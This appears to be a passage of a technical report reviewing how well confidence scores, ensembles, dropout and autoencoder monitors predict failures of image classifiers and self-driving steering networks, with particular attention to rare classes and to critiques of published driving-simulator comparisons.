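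Zhu and colleagues began with CRL, which trains a network to give higher confidence to images it has classified correctly more often during training. On the balanced CIFAR-10, CRL raised one network's AUROC for detecting errors from 90.1% to 93.6%. On the long-tailed sets, they added CRL to three training methods for imbalanced data (LA, CDT and VS). The table gives each result without and with CRL. AURC is multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

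| Training data and method | AURC | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LA | 62.1 → 63.8 | 84.5 → 85.3 | 79.0 → 78.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CDT | 69.6 → 69.9 | 83.8 → 83.9 | 78.5 → 78.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VS | 58.5 → 62.1 | 84.5 → 84.0 | 80.1 → 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100, LA | 347.4 → 345.1 | 78.5 → 78.7 | 41.7 → 41.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CDT | 339.7 → 343.9 | 78.3 → 77.9 | 42.4 → 42.4 |
| CIFAR-100, VS | 343.5 → 345.1 | 78.2 → 78.3 | 42.2 → 41.9 |

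Zhu and colleagues conclude that CRL often makes failure prediction worse on such data, and AURC got worse in five of the six cases. However, accuracy fell slightly in every case, which by itself makes AURC worse, and AUROC rose in four of the six. Most of the changes in AURC are also smaller than the spread between training runs. A more cautious reading is that CRL gave no benefit here, although it gave an improvement of more than three points on balanced data.

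Zhu and colleagues suggest that the network learns the tail classes poorly, so even its correct predictions on them have low confidence and look like errors. If the sign network reads a rare sign correctly with a confidence of 0.6 and misreads a common one with the same confidence, no threshold can separate the two. CRL may add to the problem if the network gets rare images right less often during training, because it would then learn to be less confident about them. Zhu and colleagues call their explanation intuitive, and their table pools all the classes, so it doesn't show where the correct tail predictions ranked.

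The paper's own method did better. It looks for a flat solution, meaning weights that can change slightly without much effect on the training loss, and averages the weights from several late stages of training. AUROC rose by 1.3 to 1.9 points in all six cases, and accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points. Both gains are useful, but they may come mainly from the common (head) classes.

Some errors on rare classes also do more harm than others. Li and Zhang (2025), in *Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification*, point out that calling a sick patient healthy is far more serious than calling a healthy person sick, and that sick patients are usually the rare class. They propose False Head Rate to measure how often a network mistakes rare classes for common ones. When testing a monitor, it makes sense to count these errors among the predictions it accepts. Evaluators should group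 them by correct class, because grouping by predicted class would put a pedestrian mistaken for a vehicle under vehicles.

### Rare classes mistaken for outliers

OOD detectors have a related problem with tail classes. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) examined three detectors on long-tailed CIFAR-10. For all three, the in-distribution images they wrongly rejected came mostly from tail classes, and the OOD images they wrongly accepted were mostly ones the classifier had assigned to head classes.

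Their analysis treats the detector's output as a probability P(familiar | x). They ask how it would have to change to match a detector trained on equal numbers of each class, and arrive at a multiplier:

β(x) = Σ_k γ_k(x) p_k / π_k.

Here p_k is the classifier's probability for class k, π_k is that class's share of the training data, and γ_k(x) is a factor that depends on how the data were sampled. If the K classes are equally common, every π_k and γ_k equals 1/K, so β is 1 and no correction is needed.

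Suppose two classes have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and γ is 0.5. For an image that the classifier assigns to the rare class with a probability of 0.8, β is 0.5 × (0.2/0.9 + 0.8/0.1), or about 4.1. If the detector gives this image a 20% chance of being familiar, the correction raises it to 82%. For an image assigned to the common class with a probability of 0.98, β is about 0.64, which lowers a 60% chance to 39%. The correction therefore makes the detector less likely to reject familiar images from the rare class or accept unfamiliar images that resemble the common class.

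In practice γ isn't constant. When Liu and colleagues trained a detector on long-tailed CIFAR-10, using a constant γ lowered its AUROC from 90.1% to 89.8%, while letting the network learn γ for each class and input raised it to 92.2%. Applying the formula to a trained detector without retraining it raised AUROC by less than a point.

The task is still difficult on the larger ImageNet version, where softmax confidence had an AUROC of 53.8%, hardly better than guessing. The best combination reached 75.8%, but it used half a million outlier images in training. These figures don't separate the effect of imbalance from the difficulty of the unfamiliar images.

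*MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) extends the work to medical images and explains why several kinds of detector fail on rare classes. Classifiers trained on imbalanced data give unreliable confidence for these classes. Distances are unstable because the few examples of a rare class are scattered and biased towards the features of common classes. Training on outliers can use up capacity that the network needs to learn the rare classes.

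One system has three classifiers, trained to favour common classes, rare classes or neither, and a separate component for detecting outliers. Compared with the best earlier methods, it lowered the acceptance rate for OOD images by an average of 8.45% on retinal images, 13.02% on skin images and 36.90% on tissue images. The comparison used a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. That threshold could reject every image of a class that makes up 5% of the data, so evaluating a detector for rare diseases also requires the acceptance rate for each class.

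For failure prediction, confusing rare inputs with outliers does little harm if the network usually gets them wrong. If the network misread 90 of the 100 rainy frames, rejecting them all would be sensible, although the car would then have no sign readings to use in the rain.

### Correcting confidence for rarity

Rarity may be more useful as a correction to softmax confidence than as a monitor of its own. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, define the atypicality of an input as

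a(x) = −max_k log P(x | k),

which is high if the input would be improbable in every class. They estimate P(x | k) from the network's last hidden layer with the same model of the features as the Mahalanobis score. This makes a(x) half that score plus a constant, so an engineer who has already set up that monitor can compute it at no extra cost. They define the atypicality of a class as −log P(k), which depends only on how common the class is.

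Yuksekgonul and colleagues sorted predictions by both confidence and atypicality. Among predictions with similar confidence, the atypical ones were less accurate and more overconfident. The same held for rare classes, because the networks gave too much probability to common ones. They also proved that, for a simple two-class model, overconfidence grows with atypicality and the effect is stronger with less training data.

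High softmax confidence is less reliable on a rare input than on a typical one. For example, a network classified a toy hog with high confidence, although it was unlike anything in the training data. Low confidence on a typical input usually reflects real ambiguity, as with a picture that could be labelled either "hog" or "comic book".

The correction builds on temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by a number τ before applying softmax. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that atypical inputs need a different τ. Suppose a rainy frame has two class scores that differ by 4, giving a confidence of 0.98, and a sunny frame has two that differ by 3, giving 0.95. If τ is 2 for rainy frames and 1 for sunny ones, the rainy frame's confidence drops to 0.88 and it becomes the riskier of the two. Using the same τ for both frames would not change their order.

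Recalibrating this way improved calibration and accuracy. In a case study on skin lesions, it also improved performance across skin tones without using skin-tone labels. Before using the correction in a monitor, engineers should check whether it raises the AUROC within each group and not only between groups.

In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine the same two ideas to decide which unlabelled test images people should label first. This task also requires ranking the likely errors at the top. Their ambiguity score compares the predicted class with its closest rival, and their atypicality score measures how well the predicted class's training images support the prediction. Each score can detect errors that the other misses.

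The method bases both scores on nearest neighbours and sets the number of neighbours, k, in proportion to the size of the class. At a ratio of 10%, a class with 1,000 images uses the 100th neighbour and a class with 10 images uses the nearest one. A fixed k would make every small class look sparse. Compared with 23 alternatives, the method ranked errors best in 14 of 18 tests and second-best in the other four. The tests covered ordinary, corrupted and adversarial inputs, so they provide little evidence about rare classes in particular.

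### Finding rare groups without labels

A per-group table covers only groups that someone has recorded. *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi, 2019) presents a way to look for rare varieties within common classes. For each class, the method counts how many training images activate each unit in the network's last hidden layer. To calculate the "commonality" of a new image, it takes the counts for the predicted class and divides the sum for the units the image activates by the sum for all units. If three units have counts of 900, 800 and 100, an image that activates the first two scores 0.94, and one that activates only the third scores 0.06.

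Nine groups of volunteers looked at the digits with the lowest and highest scores. Eight groups noticed that the uncommon 4s had a closed, triangular top, and six noticed that the uncommon 7s had a bar across the stem. Only 6% of the 4s and 13% of the 7s in the training images had these features. Among photographs of cats, the uncommon ones were mostly light-coloured.

Paterson and colleagues also used the score as a monitor, rejecting images with unusually low values:

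| | Handwritten digits | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Images rejected | 356 of 10,000 | 190 of 4,989 |
| Error rate among rejected images | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Error rate overall | 0.87% | 10.5% |
| Share of all errors caught | About 46% | About 7% |

The share of errors caught can be calculated from the published figures. On the digits, the score concentrates errors very well, although nearly nine out of ten rejected images were classified correctly. On the cats and dogs, it is a poor monitor because it misses 93% of the errors. Light-coloured cats, the rare variety, didn't stand out among 25 randomly chosen misclassified cats, which suggests that they weren't the main source of errors, though the sample is small. The method seems better suited to finding groups before a test than to predicting failures in use.

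### Whether ensembles help rare groups

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) argue in *FAIR-Ensemble* that deep ensembles help rare groups by improving accuracy. They trained 20 copies of each network and compared the ten classes on which a single network did best with the ten on which it did worst. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, ensembling raised accuracy from 92.0% to 94.2% on the best classes and from 49.7% to 59.1% on the worst. Average accuracy levelled off after four or five members, but the worst classes kept improving with 20 or more. The worst classes' relative gains were also larger on heavily corrupted images.

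The classes in that test were difficult but not rare, because CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in each class. Ko and colleagues may also have exaggerated the effect by how they chose the classes. If they used the test images to find a single network's worst classes, that network did badly on some of them by chance, and any other network would tend to do better on those.

Their test on photographs of faces avoids both problems. The task was to tell blond from dark hair, and only 6% of the blond people in the data were men. The ensemble raised accuracy on blond men from 9.4% to 21.8%, while average accuracy rose from 92.0% to 94.0%. Despite this large relative gain, the ensemble was still wrong about nearly four out of five blond men. Jones and colleagues used the same photographs and task when they found that stricter thresholds lowered the worst group's accuracy.

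Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*. They trained 1,000 networks of five designs and tested ensembles of ten on two datasets of face images and one of chest X-rays. Each of the 15 tasks paired a prediction target with a grouping of people by age, gender or race.

Ensembles improved overall performance on every task, but they sometimes widened the gaps between groups, and the largest changes in these gaps were increases. In predicting age on the FairFace collection, accuracy rose by 2.2 points, but the share of positive cases recognised rose only for men, which widened the gap between men and women on that measure by 1.7 points. On other tasks, the gap narrowed or showed no clear change. When ensembles predicted gender, for example, the gap between younger and older people shrank by 0.7 points.

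The proposed cause is that ensemble members disagree more about some groups than about others. Schweighofer and colleagues measure this by subtracting the members' average log-probability for the correct class from the ensemble's log-probability:

log((1/M) Σ_m p_m) − (1/M) Σ_m log p_m.

If two members give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the result (with natural logarithms) is −0.51 − (−0.65) = 0.14. If both give it 0.6, the result is 0, meaning that averaging brought no improvement.

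They tested the explanation on pictures of clothes. Each input for one group contained the same picture twice, and each input for the other contained two different pictures of the same kind of garment. The second group's inputs gave the networks more ways to reach an answer, so the ensemble's members disagreed more, and only that group benefited from the ensemble. They then gradually increased the information in the extra picture, and the gap between the groups grew along with the disagreement.

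This explanation also fits the results of Ko and colleagues, where the ensemble members' predictions differed most on the worst classes. An ensemble seems to help a group when its members make different mistakes on it, which is unlikely if they all rely on the chest tube. Many of the groups in the later study also weren't rare, since the researchers divided people at age 40 to get two groups of roughly equal size.

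The remedy that worked was to choose a separate decision threshold for each group. An ensemble's probabilities are better calibrated than a single network's, so the best threshold for each group was clear and stable. With these thresholds, the age-prediction ensemble was as fair as its average member and kept its higher accuracy. This method requires data on which group each input belongs to. A car can detect rain with a sensor, for example, but a hospital's software may have no record of a patient's race.

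These thresholds decide which answer the system gives. An engineer could also set a separate rejection threshold for each group, but that would only help if the monitor ranks errors above correct answers within the group. The monitor hardly does this in the rain example, so most of the extra readings that a stricter threshold for rain would reject would be correct.

### Direct comparisons on rare inputs

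No published experiment appears to score ensembles, dropout and a separate external monitor on the same rare inputs. The nearest direct evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, who found that softmax confidence and dropout both favoured the groups that were already doing well. Neither Ko and colleagues nor Schweighofer and colleagues measured whether an ensemble's uncertainty catches errors in the groups they studied.

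Two studies use methods similar to those compared in this report. The comparison by Weiss and colleagues included softmax, dropout, ensembles and an autoencoder, but it grouped difficult inputs by type, such as ambiguous ones, rather than by how rare they were in training. The autoencoder's average AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 1.00 between tests, so its performance on rare inputs would be hard to predict from its performance on others. *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks* (2019) addresses faults in technical systems, which are usually missing or underrepresented in training data. It trains a dropout classifier and an autoencoder jointly in a single network, so the autoencoder isn't an external monitor.

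A direct test would vary rarity and keep everything else the same. Engineers could train the sign network on footage with 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 rainy frames, keeping the total number of frames constant. They would train the dropout network, the ensemble and the autoencoder on each version and test them all on the same few hundred rainy frames. For each version, they would record the network's error rate in rain, the share of those errors that each monitor catches and the share of correct readings it rejects. If the autoencoder begins to accept rain at 10 frames but the network doesn't read rainy signs reliably until 1,000, the autoencoder is unsafe as a monitor throughout that range. The experiment would also show whether ensemble members still disagree about rain at 10 frames or already make the same mistakes.

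## Comparing internal and external monitors by the cause of the failure

Experiments that compare external monitors with dropout and ensembles group failures by cause rather than by rarity, and the best monitor depends on the cause. An autoencoder can be nearly perfect at detecting images that belong to no class but close to chance on ambiguous ones. In one driving study, an autoencoder did better than small ensembles in extreme weather but much worse when the steering network was faulty, although the ensembles were probably not detecting the fault itself.

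### Ambiguous, corrupted and invalid images

Weiss and colleagues wanted images that would be ambiguous to anyone, not only to one network, and standard test sets contain very few. They generated their own from two collections of small grey images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothes. An autoencoder can produce new images if someone picks a code and runs only the decoder, so a code halfway between those of two digits may give an image that resembles both. This often fails with an ordinary autoencoder, because the path from the 0s to the 7s can run through the 4s. Weiss and colleagues got around the problem like this:

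1. Train a separate autoencoder on each pair of classes, such as 3 and 8, with two numbers in each code.
2. Alongside it, train a discriminator, a network that tries to tell the codes of real images from points drawn from two target clusters. The encoder learns to fool it, which pushes the codes of the two classes into separate clusters with a gap between them.
3. Choose points in the gap, favouring places where a small step changes the decoded image most, so that the images vary.
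4. Decode each point and use the discriminator to estimate the probability of each class.
5. Discard any image whose two probabilities differ by more than 0.25.

The least ambiguous test image therefore has estimated probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. For each collection, they made 10,000 test images and 20,000 training images, with a looser limit of 0.4 for the training images.

Networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images chose the likelier class for only 53% of the ambiguous digits, but that class was among their top two answers 98% of the time. This is what one would expect if each image fits two classes about equally well. However, the method that generated the images produced a few digits that most people would read as a plain 0, and many of its clothing images are unrealistic, such as a blend of a shoe and a bag.

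Weiss and colleagues then tested 16 monitors on four network designs, training each design five times. The monitors had to separate ordinary test images from ambiguous, adversarial, corrupted or invalid ones. The invalid images were clothes shown to the digit classifier and digits shown to the clothing classifier. In this table of average AUROC values, the first number in each cell is for the digit classifier and the second for the clothing classifier:

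| Monitor | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97, 0.92 | 0.79, 0.61 | 0.78, 0.72 | 0.79, 0.74 |
| Dropout, averaged confidence | 0.96, 0.91 | 0.79, 0.61 | 0.80, 0.73 | 0.80, 0.77 |
| Ensemble, averaged confidence | 0.97, 0.90 | Not tested | 0.84, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.64 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.84, 0.57 | Not tested | 0.84, 0.76 | 0.88, 0.70 |
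| Mahalanobis distance | 0.31, 0.32 | 0.94, 0.86 | 0.87, 0.83 | 0.98, 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 0.62, 0.53 | 0.95, 0.80 | 0.84, 0.77 | 1.00, 0.49 |

On ambiguous images, a monitor's performance depends more on what it measures than on whether it is internal or external. Monitors based on averaged class probabilities did very well, and plain softmax entropy matched an ensemble of 20 networks on the digits. Monitors that measure familiarity did badly. The Mahalanobis distance, an internal method, was worse than the autoencoder, and its AUROC of 0.31 means that it usually rated ambiguous digits as more familiar than ordinary ones. Mutual information was also weaker, as expected from its formula, because it is low when ensemble members agree, even if they agree that the class is uncertain.

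The autoencoder's ability to detect invalid images depended on its training data. When trained on digits, it separated clothes from digits almost perfectly, but when trained on clothes, it was no better than chance at flagging digits. Weiss and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder that can reconstruct detailed images can also reconstruct simple ones. The Mahalanobis distance scored at least 0.95 in both cases, so it was the safer choice for inputs of the wrong type.

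Training on ambiguous images probably helped the softmax methods. Weiss and colleagues included these images so that the ambiguous test images would not also be unfamiliar. This separates the effect of ambiguity from that of unfamiliarity, but few engineers have such images. When they trained networks without them, the top two answers matched the two intended classes for only 32% of the ambiguous digits, compared with 95% when they included them. The probabilities of a network trained without them are a poorer guide to ambiguity, but the Mahalanobis distance and the autoencoder monitor might do better because the test images would be unfamiliar. The same autoencoders generated the ambiguous training and test images, which may be why the test images had such low Mahalanobis distances.

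All these figures measure how well a monitor separates kinds of image, not how well it predicts failures. It is also unclear whether the monitors rank in the same order for every network design, because the appendix that is meant to give separate results for the four designs prints the same averages for all of them, apparently by mistake.

### Driving in bad weather and with faulty networks

Grewal and colleagues compared dropout and ensembles with SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor, on a lane-keeping task. A steering network called DAVE-2 drove single laps in Udacity's simulator at a constant 30 miles per hour. The recordings covered three situations:

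- **Extreme weather:** 21 laps with rain, snow, fog or a day–night cycle, and large changes in light.
- **Moderate weather:** 30 laps with rain, snow or fog at ten strengths, without the changes in light.
- **Faulty networks:** laps in sunshine by networks that a tool called DeepCrime had damaged on purpose, for example by mislabelling training images or setting a poor learning rate.

The cars left the road 265 times. The monitors scored the recorded images afterwards, so their alarms couldn't affect the driving. Grewal and colleagues checked for an alarm one, two and three seconds before each failure. The cars covered about 40 metres in three seconds, which earlier work in the simulator found to be enough to avoid leaving the road.

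The fourth monitor in the comparison, ThirdEye, is an internal method that tracks which parts of the image affect the steering. These are the F3 scores, which weight missed failures more heavily than false alarms, averaged over the three warning times:

| Test | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 10 | Ensemble of 50 | Dropout, 32 runs | SelfOracle | ThirdEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 87% | 87% | 100% | 71% | 92% | 66% |
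| Moderate weather | 89% | 93% | 90% | 67% | 76% | 47% |
| Faulty networks | 93% | 95% | 93% | 90% | 57% | 84% |
| Average | 90% | 92% | 94% | 76% | 75% | 66% |

Dropout averaged 73% with 64 runs and 74% with 128, so extra runs did not help. The ensembles' lead over SelfOracle and ThirdEye was statistically significant.

In extreme weather, SelfOracle beat the two smaller ensembles because it raised fewer false alarms. Of the small ensembles' alarms, 42% were correct, compared with 72% of SelfOracle's, but the ensembles caught every failure and SelfOracle missed a few. An engineer who cares only about missed failures would still choose a small ensemble over SelfOracle. The ensemble of 50 caught every failure with no false alarms. According to the paper's abstract, ensembles detect most failures without any false alarms, but this was not true of the smaller ones in extreme weather.

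The share of failures caught changes with the warning time, and by very different amounts. In each cell below, the first number is for one second before the failure and the second for three seconds before:

| Test | Ensemble of 5 | Dropout, 32 runs | SelfOracle | ThirdEye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 100%, 100% | 93%, 96% | 100%, 89% | 93%, 93% |
| Moderate weather | 100%, 70% | 100%, 63% | 98%, 62% | 87%, 62% |
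| Faulty networks | 100%, 81% | 100%, 88% | 82%, 41% | 99%, 91% |

In moderate weather, the four monitors caught between 62% and 70% of failures three seconds ahead, so the ensemble's higher F3 score came mostly from fewer false alarms. With faulty networks, the internal methods caught at least 81% of failures three seconds ahead, about twice as many as SelfOracle.

### Running costs in driving

Grewal and colleagues measured processing time on a desktop computer's main processor, without a graphics card:

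| Monitor | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 13.6 ms |
| Dropout, 128 runs | 46.9 ms |
| SelfOracle | 12.8 ms |

One ensemble member took about 0.5 ms and one dropout run about 0.4 ms, so dropout was slower only because it needed more runs. ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles. Even if that refers to the ensemble of five, ThirdEye took about a quarter of a second per image. The camera in some of these recordings took about ten images per second, so ThirdEye could not have kept up with it on that computer.

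Dropout used the least memory, at 635 MB. ThirdEye used 7.3 GB, more than five times as much as the ensemble of 50, though much less than SelfOracle. Each steering network takes up only about 4.7 MB, so even a large ensemble needed relatively little memory. The networks in a modern driving system can be thousands of times larger, and running five copies of one would take much more memory.

Grewal and colleagues trained 138 networks to build ensembles of different sizes. An engineer who chooses a five-member ensemble would still have to check that each network can drive.

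### ThirdEye and its attention maps

Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, introduced the attention-map monitor as an alternative to SelfOracle. An attention map gives every pixel a value for how much a small change in it would alter the steering angle. If f(x) is the angle for image x, the map is the derivative

h(x) = ∂f(x)/∂x.

This derivative can jump sharply between nearly identical images. To smooth it, ThirdEye makes 20 copies of the image with random noise added, computes a map for each and averages the maps. In normal driving, the highest values lie along the edges of the road, but before a failure, some move to the background.

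ThirdEye turns the maps into a score in one of three ways:

- the average value of the map;
- the average change from one map to the next, on the idea that a network whose attention keeps shifting is unsure;
- the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on maps from normal driving.

In one example, a car driven by a faulty network missed a right-hand bend and went straight off the road. ThirdEye's score rose sharply a few seconds earlier, but SelfOracle's reconstruction error crossed its threshold only after the car had left the road.

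Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye on 349 failures, two thirds of them by faulty networks. The versions based on changes and on reconstruction each had an average F3 of 85%, compared with 57% for SelfOracle. Two years later, Grewal and colleagues reran the change-based version and SelfOracle on largely the same recordings, and their order reversed:

| Test | ThirdEye, 2022 | ThirdEye, 2024 | SelfOracle, 2022 | SelfOracle, 2024 |
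|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 80% | 66% | 33% | 92% |
| Moderate weather | 80% | 47% | 69% | 76% |
| Faulty networks | 96% | 84% | 69% | 57% |
| Average | 85% | 66% | 57% | 75% |

Part of the reversal seems to come from an arithmetic mistake. For extreme weather, the 2022 results list SelfOracle's precision as 23%, its recall as 87% and its F3 score as 33%, but that precision and recall give an F3 score of 68%. Correcting the score would raise SelfOracle's average to about 69% and cut ThirdEye's lead from 28 points to 16.

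The evaluation also changed. The 2022 study counted every second as 15 frames, although different computers had recorded the laps at different frame rates. Grewal and colleagues used each recording's actual rate. They also set a stricter threshold for SelfOracle, which reduced its false alarms. Such details can reverse the order of two monitors, which is a good reason not to read much into their average scores. The result for faulty networks is more reliable, since ThirdEye led SelfOracle by 27 points there in both studies.

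### How strong the driving comparison is

Grewal and colleagues used the test drives to choose thresholds with target false alarm rates of 0.1% for ensembles, 1% for dropout and SelfOracle, and 5% for ThirdEye. Dropout and ensembles also benefited from more tuning. They selected the best of many dropout settings and of 30 ensembles, but for SelfOracle and ThirdEye they kept the designs that had worked best in earlier studies.

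The paper is also unclear about which laps were used to count false alarms. One passage describes counting them on ordinary sunny laps, but another describes measuring precision in anomalous conditions. If the sunny laps were used, each test had only one, driven by a network without faults and apparently also used to set the thresholds. A precision of 42% or 72% would then depend on a handful of alarms in a single lap.

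This matters most for the faulty networks. Stocco and colleagues also describe counting false alarms on laps that the undamaged network drove in sunny weather. If a badly trained network always had unusual attention maps, even when driving safely, ThirdEye would raise an alarm throughout the lap and catch every failure, and none of the unnecessary alarms would count against it. To rule this out, researchers would need to count alarms while the faulty networks are still driving well.

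### Which network produced the scores

Stocco and colleagues state that they computed the attention maps for ThirdEye's scores with the 20 damaged networks that had driven the laps. Grewal and colleagues don't state which networks they used for dropout and ensembles, but their description suggests healthy substitutes. They trained networks for these two methods, kept only those that could drive several laps in normal conditions without an error, and used them to score the existing recordings.

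If so, a faulty network drove the car off the road while several networks without the fault received the same camera images and predicted different steering. The monitor used neither the outputs nor the hidden values of the faulty network. Dropout and ensembles were therefore external monitors in that test, like SelfOracle, except that they had been trained to steer and SelfOracle to reconstruct images.

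Dropout and ensembles could still predict the failures because a drifting car's camera records unusual views. Healthy networks with little training on such views would disagree about how to recover. SelfOracle receives the same images, but a shift in the car's position may change its reconstruction error only slightly, since most of the picture is still road, grass and sky. On this reading, the scores of about 90% for dropout and ensembles are evidence that a monitor trained on the driving task detects dangerous positions better than an autoencoder, not that a network's own uncertainty reveals its faults.

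In practice, an engineer who had several healthy networks would let one of them drive. The realistic danger is an unnoticed fault, such as a batch of wrong labels, which an ensemble trained on the same data would share. If the labels for left-hand bends are all five degrees too small, every member turns five degrees too little and the variance between their predictions stays low.

The weather tests have a milder version of this problem. An older DAVE-2 network drove those laps, but the retrained networks scored them. The retrained networks are reasonable stand-ins for the older one because they had the same basic design and learned from driving images in the same collection.

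### When the monitors share the fault

In *MARMOT*, Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues (2023) built dropout and ensemble monitors from the faulty networks. For each kind of damage, they trained an ensemble of ten networks with that damage, and for each faulty network, they trained a version with dropout active. They compared these monitors with SelfOracle and with their own monitor, which checks how the steering responds to small changes in the image.

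They used the same DAVE-2 recordings as the earlier studies, as well as a real vehicle, a small four-wheeled robot that follows a track marked with coloured tape. They damaged some of the robot's networks by changing the learning rate, adding noise to training images or replacing up to 20% of the steering angles with random ones. In other tests, the networks were sound and the researchers applied blur, fog or noise to the camera images, or altered the track, for instance by covering its lines or placing an obstacle on it. These are the AUROC values, with two numbers where the robot drove two circuits:

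| Test | SelfOracle | Dropout | Ensemble of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, bad weather | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Simulator, faulty networks | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Robot, altered images | 0.26, 0.52 | 0.17, 0.74 | 0.46, 0.85 |
| Robot, altered track | 0.32, 0.28 | 0.02, 0.55 | 0.17, 0.60 |
| Robot, faulty networks | 0.39, 0.31 | 0.62, 0.69 | 0.72, 0.75 |

In the simulator, dropout and ensembles lost their advantage on faulty networks. At the thresholds the researchers chose, SelfOracle caught 79% of these networks' failures, dropout 46% and the ensemble 22%. This would be expected if the strong results of Grewal and colleagues came from healthy substitute networks. SelfOracle's 79% is also close to the 82% it caught one second ahead in their study. Here, however, an alarm counted at any time before the car left the road, so SelfOracle also benefited from the last moments, when the view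 is strangest.

The order reversed on the robot, where the ensemble and dropout did better than SelfOracle on faulty networks. However, another version of SelfOracle, which used a convolutional autoencoder, matched the ensemble on one of the two circuits.

The simulator test probably favored SelfOracle, because its normal laps came from the recording on which all the monitors had trained. This would have made SelfOracle's reconstruction errors on those laps too low and inflated its AUROC. A single false alarm gave a rate of 10%, so the test had only ten normal samples. In the other test, the robot drove circuits that were absent from its training data. An autoencoder may reconstruct even a perfect lap of a new circuit poorly, which would hide the difference between safe and unsafe driving.

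The AUROC values near zero probably have a simpler cause, the difference in recording length. An alarm at any point counted for the whole recording, so each recording was judged by its highest score. On the first circuit, a normal lap lasted about 36 seconds and a recording with an altered track about 14 seconds, so the normal laps had more chances to reach a high score.

Ayerdi and colleagues also found that an ensemble performed poorly in bad weather, when the networks themselves were sound. Their ensemble of ten caught 26% of those failures in the simulator, while the ensemble of ten that Grewal and colleagues tested caught 92% in moderate weather. The two tests shared most of their weather laps. The two studies smoothed the scores and set the thresholds differently, but thresholds can't explain an AUROC of 0.73, because AUROC doesn't depend on them. It is still unclear whether an ensemble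 built from a faulty network can reveal the fault.

A better test would separate the network's fault from the car's drifting. Engineers could run the faulty network on images recorded in the middle of the lane by a human driver and compare its steering angles with the human's. These views are all ordinary, so an external monitor has no unusual input to detect. If dropout or an ensemble built from the faulty network gives higher uncertainty where the network's angles are wrong, it is detecting the fault. Computing uncertainty on the same images with networks without the fault would show how much of the benefit comes from using a substitute network.

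### Newer driving systems

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested SelfOracle on a much larger system, Baidu Apollo, in the CARLA simulator. Apollo is a complete driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. The monitors had to predict collisions up to three seconds ahead in two scenarios, a highway where other vehicles cut in and a junction where the car crossed through turning and crossing traffic.

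The internal monitor, FusionMonitor, is a network that receives signals from all four modules over the last ten time steps and outputs a collision risk. Cheng and colleagues also tested two rules that use the positions and speeds reported by the perception module. Time-to-collision estimates how soon two vehicles will meet, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) checks whether the car is keeping safe distances. The table gives the AUROC and the share of dangerous frames caught at a target false alarm rate of 5%:

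| Monitor | Highway: AUROC | Highway: caught | Junction: AUROC | Junction: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 71.1% | 23.1% | 66.3% | 21.6% |
| RSS | 68.8% | 31.8% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
| SelfOracle | 78.2% | 30.6% | 90.3% | 52.5% |
| FusionMonitor | 87.2% | 47.0% | 96.5% | 76.3% |

These collisions came from the way vehicles interacted, not from snow or fog. SelfOracle, which monitors only the input, still did fairly well at the junction and had a higher AUROC than both rules in each scenario, possibly because another vehicle fills much of the camera image just before a collision, which is rare in safe driving. An imminent collision would then change the camera image, as drifting off the road does.

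FusionMonitor did better still, but this is weak evidence that internal access helps, because Cheng and colleagues trained it on recordings with labelled collisions (33 on the highway and 110 at the junction), and SelfOracle uses no such labels. A fairer comparison would train a second network on the camera images with the same collision labels. If FusionMonitor still did better, its advantage could be attributed to the signals from inside the system.

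SelfOracle's alarms were also less steady than FusionMonitor's. When a single flagged frame counted as a warning, SelfOracle caught 97% of the highway collisions and FusionMonitor caught 81%. When a warning required ten flagged frames in a row, the figures fell to 12% and 35%. The single-frame result isn't much use in practice, because an average highway test lasted about 550 frames. At a 5% false alarm rate, a safe test of that length would have more than 25 wrongly flagged frames.

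Some of the newest driving systems use vision-language-action models, single large networks that receive camera images and output both a planned path and a written explanation. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) built monitors for one of these, Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5, that check whether the path matches the explanation. People judged 100 of 150 explanations reliable. Among those 100, 7 of the 26 paths that contradicted the explanation were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched it. The paper mentions autoencoder monitors only as related work, so its results don't indicate whether SelfOracle would do better or worse on such a model than on DAVE-2.

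## Testing whether a second monitor adds anything

Two monitors can each predict failures well and still be no better together than one alone, because they may flag the same inputs. Comparisons that rank monitors, such as the driving studies, don't test for this. Engineers who want to run a second monitor need to measure how much the two together improve on the first alone.

### Predicting failures alone and adding to another signal

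Suppose the sign network reads 1,000 signs and gets 120 wrong. Softmax confidence is low for 200 signs, including 80 errors (40%), and high for the other 800, including 40 errors (5%). The engineers have two more signals, a feature distance and a check for glare. This table gives the error rates when each signal raises a flag and when it doesn't:

| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Feature distance, all signs | 68 of 240 (28%) | 52 of 760 (7%) |
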